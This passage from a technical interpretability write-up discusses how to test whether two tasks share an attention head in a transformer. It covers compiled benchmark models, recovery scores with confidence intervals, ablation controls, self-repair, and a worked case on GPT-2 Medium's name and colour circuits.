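In test runs of 300 characters, the compiled layers produced the same text as a separate integer version of the generator. The host model's predictions also changed little. Over 16 prompts, their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.000665, and 15 of 16 continuations were identical. In a version built on a 4-billion-parameter model, 11 of 16 were identical.

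The generator includes a form of induction, in which eight memory tables record which character last followed a given context. However, the model stores these tables in recurrent layers and doesn't use attention patterns for induction.

LM², however, doesn't replace a learned head, and it avoids the main difficulties of doing so. Chawla and Dhiman widened the residual stream from 1,024 to 5,632 dimensions and added 8,192 vocabulary entries for the generator's characters and positions. The compiled layers output zero on ordinary text and mute Qwen's layers while writing a story, so they never need to read a variable that Qwen learned or write one that Qwen's layers can use. LM² therefore shows that compiled weights can work in a pretrained model's architecture, but it doesn't test whether two tasks share a head.

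Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to create the missing variables by further training. They compiled RASP programs for adding numbers, counting characters and checking balanced brackets. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Large so that a linear map could recover the compiled model's residual stream from GPT-2's. They also trained it to give right answers and to keep its predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's.

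Accuracy was 95.0% on addition, 99.2% on counting and 99.9% on brackets. Adding noise to the recovered variables did more harm than adding it in random directions, so the model was using them. But ordinary fine-tuning did at least as well on all three tasks, and the results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed:

| Test on unfamiliar inputs | Tracr-Injection | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
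| Brackets, an additional type | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, text containing only the target character | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The compiled programs themselves couldn't handle some of these tests, so not every failure counts against the method. Still, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably doesn't represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data. A map fitted for a compiled head could fail in the same way, so an experimenter should check it on text from both tasks before inserting the head. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so finding a shared head in the fine-tuned model wouldn't show that the original had one.

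### Checking the test on models with known circuits

Compiled models are already useful for checking whether a replacement test gives the right answer. An experimenter can build one model in which two tasks share a head and another in which each task has its own head, then run the same test on both.

For example, one task could be to mark every token that repeats the token before it, and the other to complete repeated strings. Both can use `previous`. If a RASP program computes `previous` once and uses it for both tasks, the compiled model has one shared previous-token head. If the program computes it twice under different names, the model should have two previous-token heads.

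Ablation alone would distinguish these models, since removing either of the two separate heads damages only one task. A more demanding control needs a single head that uses a different rule for each task. Suppose a marker gives the task, and the second task is now to mark every token that matches the first token in the text. An earlier layer could compute a variable, `target`, which is the previous position in the first task and the first position in the second. The head would then attend to the position given by `target`.

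The test should give these results if the experimenter ablates the head used in the first task, then applies the previous-token rule to it:

| Model | Ablation | Previous-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| One head, one rule | Both tasks fail | Restores both |
| Separate heads | Only the first task fails | Restores the first, with nothing to restore on the second |
| One head, two rules | Both tasks fail | Restores only the first |

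The model with two rules also shows that the result depends on how the experimenter writes the rule. The head attends to different places in the text for different reasons, but described in terms of the residual stream, it always attends to `target`. A compiled head with that second rule would restore both tasks. The same issue applies to head 15.14 in GPT-2 Medium, because different signals may determine where it reads in its two tasks. Experimenters should therefore say in advance whether their rule refers to the text or to variables that earlier layers compute.

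Passing these controls is a minimum requirement. Lindner and colleagues warn that a method may work on compiled models because their variables are neatly separated. Most weights in such models are also zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, produced more realistic models by training ordinary transformers to follow known circuits. Their benchmark has 86 small models, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of indirect object identification. The training combines three requirements:

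1. The model gives the right answer.
2. If a component in the circuit receives its output from another input, the model's answer changes as it would if the matching variable in the program had been swapped.
3. If a component outside the circuit receives its output from another input, the answer stays the same.

Without the last requirement, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answers. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until the models met the requirements for swapped outputs on all validation examples. Replacing outputs with averages also confirmed the circuits. Setting outputs to zero did not, because the training allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, and removing it had an effect. A shared-head test on these models should therefore ablate heads by replacing their outputs with averages.

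They used the 16 models to compare methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. The simpler gradient method that EAP-IG refines did poorly, possibly because the trained models had very small gradients.

InterpBench can't test whether tasks share a head as it stands, because each of its models performs only one task. Its model for indirect object identification also assigns each step to a whole layer, so it doesn't specify what any single head should do. Some programs may also be unsuitable because they don't need attention. Of the 85 Tracr programs, 59 come from *TracrBench* (2024), whose examples include a program that checks whether each token is a prime number, which an MLP can do with a lookup table.

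*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) comes closer to the models needed here by training several circuits into one transformer. A token at the start of each text identifies the task. The circuits share MLPs, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave each circuit its own attention heads and left open whether one head could do several unrelated tasks.

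Anders and Garriga-Alonso also identified a possible weakness in the InterpBench training, which swaps the output of only one unused component at a time. Two unused heads could learn to do the same job, so that either could compensate when the other is swapped. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead swapped a random subset of the unused components at each step, half of them on average. The same precaution would help in a control model with a shared head, because a hidden backup could make the shared head look unnecessary when it is ablated.

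## Measuring preservation on each task

Replacing a head's attention pattern rarely leaves performance exactly the same. Whether a four-point loss is small depends on how much performance drops without the head, which varies by task.

### The recovery score

The recovery score $R$ compares three runs on the same task: one with the original head, one with the head ablated, and one with its attention replaced by the rule.

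$$R = \frac{\text{replaced} - \text{ablated}}{\text{original} - \text{ablated}}$$

A score of 1 means that the rule restored everything the ablation took away, and 0 means that it did no better than ablation. The score is negative if the rule does more harm than ablation, and above 1 if the model does better with the rule than with its own attention. Here are three tasks with invented accuracies:

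| Task | Original | Ablated | Replaced | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 86 | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 79 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| C | 85 | 55 | 58 | 3/30 = 0.10 |

The rule works on task A and fails on task C. For a shared-head test, that failure is the most important result in the table, and averaging across tasks obscures it. The mean of the three recovery scores is 0.50, which suggests that the rule half works on every task. Averaging the accuracies first has the same problem, giving mean accuracies of 85, 61 and 74.3 and a recovery of 0.56.

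Task B provides almost no evidence. Ablation lowered accuracy by only two points, so a chance difference of one point in the replaced run changes the score by 0.50. The two-point drop may itself be due to chance. If the task has 500 items, and ablation turns 25 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so there may be no damage for the rule to repair.

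Leaving out the ablated baseline makes failures look like successes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a common score for circuits that divides the altered model's result by the original model's. With the accuracies above, task C would score 68%, though the model's accuracy on it is 65% with the head ablated.

### Margins and intervals

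Recovery measures the fraction of the ablation damage that the rule repaired. To claim that the rule preserved a task, an experimenter must also show that performance stayed within a preset margin of the original. Suppose the margin is five points. On task A, where ablation lowers performance by 40 points, staying within the margin requires a recovery of at least 1 − 5/40, or 0.875. On task B the same margin would be useless, because the ablated model is also within five points of the original. The margin should therefore be a small fraction of the ablation damage.

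Finding no significant difference between the original and the replaced runs isn't enough to show that performance is preserved, because a small enough experiment will nearly always give that result. Suppose an experimenter tests only 50 items, and the model gets 45 right originally and 41 with the rule, losing six right answers and gaining two. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about −3 to 19 percentage points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes losses too large to count as preserved performance.

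The whole interval for the loss has to lie inside the margin. On 500 items, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{500}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly three points either way. Comparing the two runs item by item usually gives a narrower interval for the difference, because most items come out the same in both. If $b$ items go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, out of $n$, the loss and its standard error are

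$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that on task A the rule turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. The loss is 4 points with a standard error of 1.25, compared with about 2.05 if the experimenter had used different items for each run. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. Even with a recovery of 0.90, then, this experiment can't claim preservation within five points. At the same rates it would need about 3,000 items. (Tests of equivalence at the 5% level conventionally use a 90% interval, which would bring that down to about 2,100.)

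The experimenter should also report a confidence interval for the recovery score. The simplest way to get one is to resample the items with replacement a few thousand times, recalculating all three accuracies and the score each time. If many prompts come from a few sentence templates, the experimenter should resample templates instead, because prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together.

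The shared-routing claim requires the rule to pass on both tasks. Requiring two passes makes a false positive less likely, so neither test needs a stricter threshold unless the experimenter tried several heads or rules and kept the one that passed. Passing on both tasks is evidence about the rule, but it isn't enough to show that the head is a module.

### Accuracy, logit difference and perplexity

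Accuracy is easy to interpret but can miss a lot of damage, as it did for greater-than in OLMo. In indirect object identification, the usual alternative is the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 for this task, which makes the right name $e^{3.5}$, or 33, times as likely as the wrong one. A replacement that halved the difference would still leave the right name almost six times as likely, so the model would answer a typical prompt correctly and accuracy would barely change. For this reason, the paper prefers a measure based on logit differences to the share of answers that a patch flips.

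The logit difference can also miss failures, because it compares only two tokens. If the replacement makes the model answer with a third word, the difference between the two names may not change at all. Large gains on prompts that were already easy can also keep the average high while the model fails on hard ones.

Probability is a less reliable substitute for the logit difference. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the two measures disagreed about how much the last token of the subject mattered. Probability can also fail to reveal components that lower the right answer's score, for example when the model already gives that answer almost no probability. Pushing the answer further down then barely changes its probability but can change its logit a lot.

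Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it is a poor measure of what one head does. If only one token in a hundred depends on the head, and removing the head raises the loss by one nat on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.01 nats and perplexity by 1%. Heads do seem to work this way. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a head's direct contribution to the right answer is substantial on only a few tokens, so they measured each head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Perplexity is more useful for checking whether a replacement harms the model in general.

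A sensible approach is to calculate recovery from logit differences, set the preservation margin in points of accuracy, and use perplexity on ordinary text as a control. The experimenter should decide how to use each measure before seeing the results, since the three won't always agree.

### The controls

A high recovery score can have causes other than the rule being right, and a low one can have causes other than the rule being wrong. Each control removes one of them:

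| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Zero and mean ablation of the head | The model doesn't need the head, or needs only a constant part of its output |
| A wrong rule in the same head | Many other patterns would have worked as well |
| The right rule in matched random heads | Any head that reads from the chosen token can supply the answer |
| A task that shouldn't use the rule | The replacement helps for a reason unrelated to the rule |
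| Loss on ordinary text | The task failed because the replacement damaged the whole model |

**Zero and mean ablation.** The recovery score depends on the kind of ablation used for its baseline. If mean ablation had left task A at 78 instead of 50, the score would have been 8/12, or 0.67. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing an output with its average removes only what varies across the prompts. An average over task prompts may keep, for instance, the information that the answer is a name, while an average over ordinary text would mostly lose it. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies of this kind and found that no two used the same method, so recovery scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Both tasks in an experiment need the same kind of average.

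Zero ablation can also do more than remove a signal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models judging statements true or false, and placed every ablation on one scale. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 swaps in the value for the opposite version. As an invented example, suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −3, which pushes the model towards "false" much harder than the false statement does. Setting it to a dataset average of 3.5 gives +0.5, which removes half of the normal signal. The size of the baseline damage therefore varies from prompt to prompt in a way the experimenter didn't choose.

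A constant attention pattern can also serve as the baseline. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablated heads by making each position attend equally to itself and every earlier position. With this baseline, the recovery score measures only the benefit of attending to the positions the rule specifies.

The wrong-category programs described earlier did so much damage that almost any reasonable rule would do better. A fairer comparison uses a wrong rule that differs from the right one only in its target. For example, if the right rule puts all its weight on the previous token, the wrong one could put it all on the token before that, with the same default at the start of the text.

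**Matched random heads.** Here the experimenter keeps the candidate head ablated and gives the rule to another head in the same layer. If performance recovers anyway, the candidate's own value-output path wasn't essential. Ablation experiments use a similar control. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in a text and found four first-layer heads that attended to it. These are the effects of setting heads to zero:

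| Heads removed | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four candidates | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four others in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 in the layer | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The four candidate heads clearly matter for recall, unlike the other four. But replacing the attention of either set raised the loss on ordinary text by nearly the same amount, so text loss alone would have made the two sets look equally important.

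Control heads don't have to come from the same layer as the target heads, but they should be comparable. For a stricter match in GPT-2 Small, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to their target set in depth, in how much removing them harmed the task, and in how much removing them changed the model's predictions. Matching on harm would suit a replacement test well, because removing the control heads would then do harm that a replacement could undo.

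Recovery should be close to zero on the kind of task recommended earlier, which shouldn't use the rule because the head has to read from somewhere else. If recovery there is 0.60, a recovery of 0.70 on the tasks of interest is much weaker evidence that they use the rule.

Replacing a head's attention with a rule's pattern can disrupt later layers simply because the head never produces a similar pattern. If the replacement raises loss on ordinary text more than ablating the head does, failure on the task is weak evidence against the rule. A smaller increase is harder to interpret, because the head may have other functions in ordinary text that the rule was not meant to cover.

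### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate how much the model uses a head, because later components may compensate for its removal. The difference between the head's direct and total effects measures this compensation. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit of the right answer, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the experimenter removes the head and lets later components respond. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

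McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In response, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

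Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after ablating single heads, a less drastic intervention than removing a whole layer. They found it on ordinary text and in several families of models. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, later components might compensate for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda call this anecdotal.

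Some self-repair is just arithmetic. The model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$, proportional to its length, before calculating logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If the head's direct effect was $D$ and its ablated output contributes nothing, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

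If a logit is 10, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the stream by 2%, then $S/S'$ is about 1.02 and the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no component has responded to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation distorts the stream's length most, which is another reason to report mean ablation as well.

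Newer experiments have looked at which components respond when heads are removed. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small has three main heads that copy the right name, and eight documented backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the main three, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. From the first drop alone, a researcher would conclude that the model hardly depends on the three main heads, even though they normally copy the name.

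*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the same compensation in GPT-2 XL, where removing ten retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Backup components supplied 0.51 of that, and most of the rest came from heads that normally suppress copying and from the rescaling. Compensation also appeared when the retrieval heads stayed active but had their weights rounded to 4 bits, so a slightly wrong attention rule could trigger it too.

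Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. In their account, some later components always oppose the signal from an earlier one, and ablating the earlier component only stops that opposition. They varied the strength of the signal in four models, and 68 of the 81 later directions they tested responded roughly in proportion. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal. The evidence is good for these components, but most of it comes from one true-or-false task, and the experiments usually altered single neurons instead of whole heads.

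### How self-repair distorts the recovery score

This dispute matters for replacement tests, because proportional compensation cancels out of the recovery score and a backup that fills gaps up to some limit does not. Suppose a head adds 2 logits and a half-right rule restores only 1 of them:

| Later components make up | Lost under ablation | Lost under the rule | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
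| 70% of whatever is missing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Whatever is missing, up to 1.4 logits | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second case the score is right but noisier, because the differences are smaller. In the third, a half-right rule looks perfect. McGrath and colleagues also found that the response is roughly proportional on average, but Rushing and Nanda report that it is uneven, so it won't be proportional on every prompt. An experimenter can check by scaling the head's output down in steps from full strength to zero. If performance holds steady and then drops sharply, something else is compensating for the lost output, and a high recovery score is not very reliable.

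One remedy is to find the backups and stop them from responding. Gong and colleagues rank every other head by how much more its removal matters once the head under study has been removed. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking placed a documented backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method has less support elsewhere. Over 12 tests covering four kinds of head, its ranking correlated only weakly (0.12 on average) with how much repair each head did.

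The experimenter can then freeze the backup heads at their outputs from the original run in all three runs. The original score doesn't change, and the ablated and replaced scores no longer include compensation from the backups. But freezing a later head also blocks any effect the candidate normally has through that head. For example, freezing an induction head would make the previous-token head that feeds it look useless.

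Another remedy is to treat several heads as one group. In Xu's model, removing the most important of the four recall heads left accuracy at 59.6%, while removing all four left it at 15.1%. A rule applied to all four therefore has much more lost accuracy to recover than a rule applied to any one of them. However, the result applies to the group, and the rule may suit only some of its heads. Xu identified the four by their behavior on one task, so they may not all attend in the same way on another.

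For heads that write the answer themselves, the experimenter can avoid the problem by calculating recovery from direct effects:

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \frac{D_{\text{replaced}} - D_{\text{ablated}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $D$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit minus its direct contribution to the wrong answer's, computed with the rescaling factor from the original run. Later parts of the model cannot affect $D$. But many heads influence the answer only through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones, so for a previous-token head this score would divide by a number close to zero. Such heads need the ordinary recovery score, which lets later components respond.

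## A worked case: two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

The GPT-2 Medium study that Merullo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024 seems to be the closest published experiment to a full shared-head test. They took heads that help the model with indirect object identification, forced their attention in a second task, Colored Objects, and nearly doubled the model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the heads can work in the second task, but much weaker evidence that the model normally uses them there.

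### The two tasks

On 1,000 indirect object identification sentences like the one about Matthew, Robert and the ring, GPT-2 Medium always gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one.

A Colored Objects prompt starts with a solved example about three other objects. It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by the question "What color is the pencil?" and "A:". The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

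Merullo and colleagues already knew Colored Objects from earlier work and had noticed that both tasks require choosing one item from a list of options. Because they didn't choose the pair at random, their results can't show how often two arbitrary tasks share heads.

### What each type of head does

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had traced indirect object identification to 26 heads in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues used path patching and found the same steps in GPT-2 Medium, then repeated the analysis for the Colored Objects task.

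| Type of head | Examples | With "Robert gave a ring to" | With "What color is the pencil?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 | Detect that "Robert" has occurred before | Detect that "pencil" has occurred before |
| Inhibition heads | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | Steer the mover heads away from "Robert" | Attend to all the colours, with no useful effect |
| Content gatherer heads | 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 | Not in the circuit | Bring "pencil" to the last position |
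| Mover heads | 15.14, 16.15, 18.5 | Copy "Matthew" | Copy a colour, ideally "blue" |
| Negative mover head | 19.1 | Attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its logit | Attends mostly to the first token |

(Parts of the paper give the third inhibition head as 13.14, so anyone repeating the experiment should check.)

Both circuits begin by detecting a repeated word and end by copying an answer, but they use the repetition in opposite ways. In the sentence about the ring, the repeated name is the wrong answer. The inhibition heads write a signal at the last position that changes the mover heads' queries, so the mover heads attend less to "Robert" and more to "Matthew". In Colored Objects, the repeated word shows which object the question is about. The content gatherer heads carry that information to the last position, where it helps the mover heads find the colour.

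Merullo and colleagues tested the content gatherer heads by blocking their attention from the last position to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about chance level. Blocking only the name of the object had a similar effect, and so did setting the heads' outputs to zero. Blocking the word "color" did not lower accuracy, probably because the rest of the prompt already shows that the answer is a colour.

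The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects but don't help. They spread their attention over the three colours and the answer to the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Patching in their outputs from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover head usually put less than 5% of its attention on the colours and accounted for about 1% of the logit difference.

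The mover heads matter in both tasks, though to different degrees. In Colored Objects, heads 15.14 and 16.15 accounted for 28% and 13% of the logit difference. Head 18.5 was much more important for names than for colours.

### How far the circuits overlap

The two circuits share 25 heads. Four more appear only in the circuit for names (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three appear only in the circuit for colours (the content gatherers). The overlap is therefore 78% of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit. It would be 86% as a share of the names circuit alone, or 89% as a share of the colours circuit.

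These numbers also depend on a threshold. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, which they judged to be the lowest cut-off that included the heads they had identified for both tasks. They say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

The greater-than circuit has 18 components, of which four also appear in the Colored Objects circuit and three in the circuit for names. The circuit for naming a country's capital has 16 components, of which four appear in both the Colored Objects and names circuits. These overlaps are shares of a single circuit, so the comparable figure for names and colours is 86% or 89%. Not every pair of tasks in GPT-2 Medium therefore overlaps as much as names and colours do. But all four heads shared with the capitals task are mover heads, so some heads do seem to have a very general use.

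The overlap in individual heads disappears by GPT-2 XL. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in XL. Even in XL, four of the top ten heads for names act as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) similarly found that the algorithm for indirect object identification often stays the same while the heads that carry it out change. Experimenters therefore have to look for shared heads again in each new model, and there may not be any.

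### Forcing the unused heads to work

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that an inhibition signal would help with the colour task, because the model's only difficulty was choosing among three options. So they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend from the last position to the two wrong colours. For the question about the pencil, they split each head's attention evenly between "black" and "yellow".

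| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Forcing all four heads corrected about 441 of the 504 wrong answers and introduced no new errors. The separate gains, 28.5 and 31.9 points, add up to 60.4, which is more than the 50.4 points the model could gain. So for at least a tenth of the prompts, either intervention alone must have been enough to correct the answer.

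The two interventions work differently. The negative mover lowers the logit of any word it attends to, so forcing it onto two wrong answers makes both less likely, whatever the rest of the model does. The inhibition heads mostly have to act through the mover heads, which come several layers later and whose attention nobody forced. (Head 12.3 also lowers the logits of the words it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the gain.)

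If the inhibition heads work as they do with names, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. For every head they hadn't forced, Merullo and colleagues also compared the growth in its contribution with its importance before the intervention. The rank correlation was 0.69, so the heads that gained most tended to be the ones that were already important.

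### Why the mover heads are better evidence than the accuracy

The forced pattern contains the answer, because marking two of the three colours as wrong identifies the third. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the heads could have found the wrong colours themselves.

The inhibition heads may not have been able to do this. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns isn't yet available when these heads run. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so some of that information would arrive too late. If so, the forced pattern gave the inhibition heads information that the model hadn't yet computed at that layer.

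Researchers can leak an answer in this way unintentionally. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit for names in GPT-2 Small on prompts that repeat both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary a drink. The rule "avoid the repeated name" no longer gives an answer on these prompts. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit on its own fell only from 3.12 to 2.72, so it outperformed the full model. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit scored 3.17 and the full model 1.23.

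This happened because the procedure for isolating the circuit averaged out every path into the heads that detect repetition except the one from the second "John", which is the wrong answer. Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John". The experimenters had in effect chosen which name the inhibition heads would suppress, much as Merullo and colleagues did deliberately with colours. Whenever a replacement outperforms the original model, experimenters should suspect that they have supplied information about the answer.

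The response of the mover heads is stronger evidence that the connection between the two types of head works in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose where the inhibition heads attended, but the mover heads computed their own attention from what the inhibition heads wrote. Their attention shifted away from the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, even though the prompt had a different format and a different kind of answer.

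The graphs of attention to the wrong colours and of logit difference cover only the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly before the intervention. This keeps the before-and-after comparison fair but leaves out the prompts that the intervention corrected. The correlation of 0.69 is also less specific than it looks, because any change that helped the model choose the right colour would probably increase the contribution of the heads that copy colours.

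The inhibition heads may have carried different content in the two tasks. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that these heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name, where earlier heads have recorded the position of the first mention. The forced heads in GPT-2 Medium attended directly to "black", which the question doesn't repeat. They could have picked up the position of "black", its identity or both. Comparing what the heads write in each task would help settle this.

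### The controls with other heads

Merullo and colleagues don't report forcing any other heads to attend to the wrong colours. Without that control, we can't rule out that many heads in layers 12 and 13 would have pushed the mover heads in the same direction.

The nearest control is in *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a later study of GPT-2 Small. It replaced the output of an inhibition head with a fixed vector derived from the head's weights and varied the vector's size and sign. Depending on the sign, a mover head avoided either the first or the second name in the sentence, whatever the names were. Random heads didn't have this effect, and neither did a head with another function that also strongly influences the same mover head. This is good evidence that inhibition heads have a special role in GPT-2 Small, but the experiment didn't test GPT-2 Medium, and it bypassed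 the heads' attention.

The later study also included a second task, in which one sentence lists things to buy, the next repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing item. Setting the signals of three inhibition heads raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three items, and to about 51% with eight, which is roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. However, the researchers chose each setting according to the position of the right answer, so this gain has the same weakness as the gain on colours.

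Two controls would make the result for GPT-2 Medium much stronger. The first would force the attention of matched heads from the same layers onto the wrong colours. The second would force the attention of the inhibition heads onto the right colour and one wrong colour, for example "blue" and "black". If the heads suppress what they attend to, the model should switch to "yellow", an error that an intervention with only a general benefit wouldn't produce.

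The forced pattern clearly changed the model's answers, but nobody seems to have compared that change with matched controls, as Quirke did.

### Repairing a task and preserving a task

Merullo and colleagues improved a model's performance on a task it often failed by intervening on it. Testing whether an intervention preserves performance requires starting with a model that already succeeds at the task.

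A repair shows what a head could do if something else gave it the right target, while preservation is evidence about what the head already does. For example, Colored Objects doesn't depend on the inhibition heads, and their usual output slightly harms the model's performance, yet forcing their attention produces one of the largest gains in the study. On its own, that gain could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model uses these heads to answer questions about colours.

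The recovery score isn't meaningful here either, because ablating the inhibition heads would probably do little or no damage for the forced pattern to repair.

Another limitation is that Merullo and colleagues forced the heads' attention only in Colored Objects, not in indirect object identification, where the model already succeeds. Their pattern wouldn't transfer directly, because "attend to the two wrong colours" has no meaning in a sentence about names. A broader instruction, such as "attend to the wrong answers", would cover both tasks, but the code implementing it would have to be able to solve them.

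### The experiment that would complete the test

The inhibition heads aren't suitable for a complete test, because only one of the tasks depends on them. The induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 are better candidates, since Merullo and colleagues found that all three contribute to both tasks. These heads also contribute to greater-than, which could serve as a third task.

The experimenter could choose the simple induction rule in advance, but limit attention to the token after the most recent match. From the second "Robert", attention goes to the word after the first "Robert". From "pencil" in the question, it goes to the comma after "pencil" in the list. The limit is needed because the solved example may also mention a pencil.

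Colored Objects needs some changes first. Accuracy is 49.6% and chance is 33%, so ablation can lower accuracy by only about 16 points before it reaches chance. Keeping just the 496 prompts that the model gets right wouldn't solve this. If the model answered some prompts reliably and chose at random on the rest, it would answer about 24% reliably and get another 25% right by chance, so about half of those 496 answers would be luck. Almost any disturbance would then make some of them wrong. It would be better to keep only questions that the model answers correctly in all six orders of the three objects, and to use the logit difference as the main measure.

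The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Replace the outputs of the three induction heads with averages, and check that both tasks suffer clearly more than they do when matched heads lose their outputs.
2. Insert the same rule into all three heads, with every learned weight unchanged, and calculate the recovery score for each task separately.
3. Repeat this with a wrong rule that attends one token too far along, and with the right rule in matched heads while the three candidates remain ablated.
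4. Run the rule on prompts that repeat both names. The model does worse on these, and a faithful replacement should do worse too.

If the two tasks share the heads' routing, the rule should restore most of the lost performance on both, and neither control should restore nearly as much. If the routing differs, the rule should restore performance on one task and leave the other near its ablated level. Failure on both wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

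The mover heads could provide a contrasting case. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 matter in both tasks, but a rule that works for names shouldn't work for colours. One such rule is to attend equally to every possible answer that occurs only once in the current sentence or question. This selects only "Matthew" in the names task but "blue", "black" and "yellow" in the colours task, so the heads would no longer attend to one colour more than the others. The rule should therefore restore performance on names and do little for colours. If it restored both, the recovery would have to come from something other than which answer the heads attend to, and a success with the induction heads would be less convincing too.

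## What preservation shows about modularity

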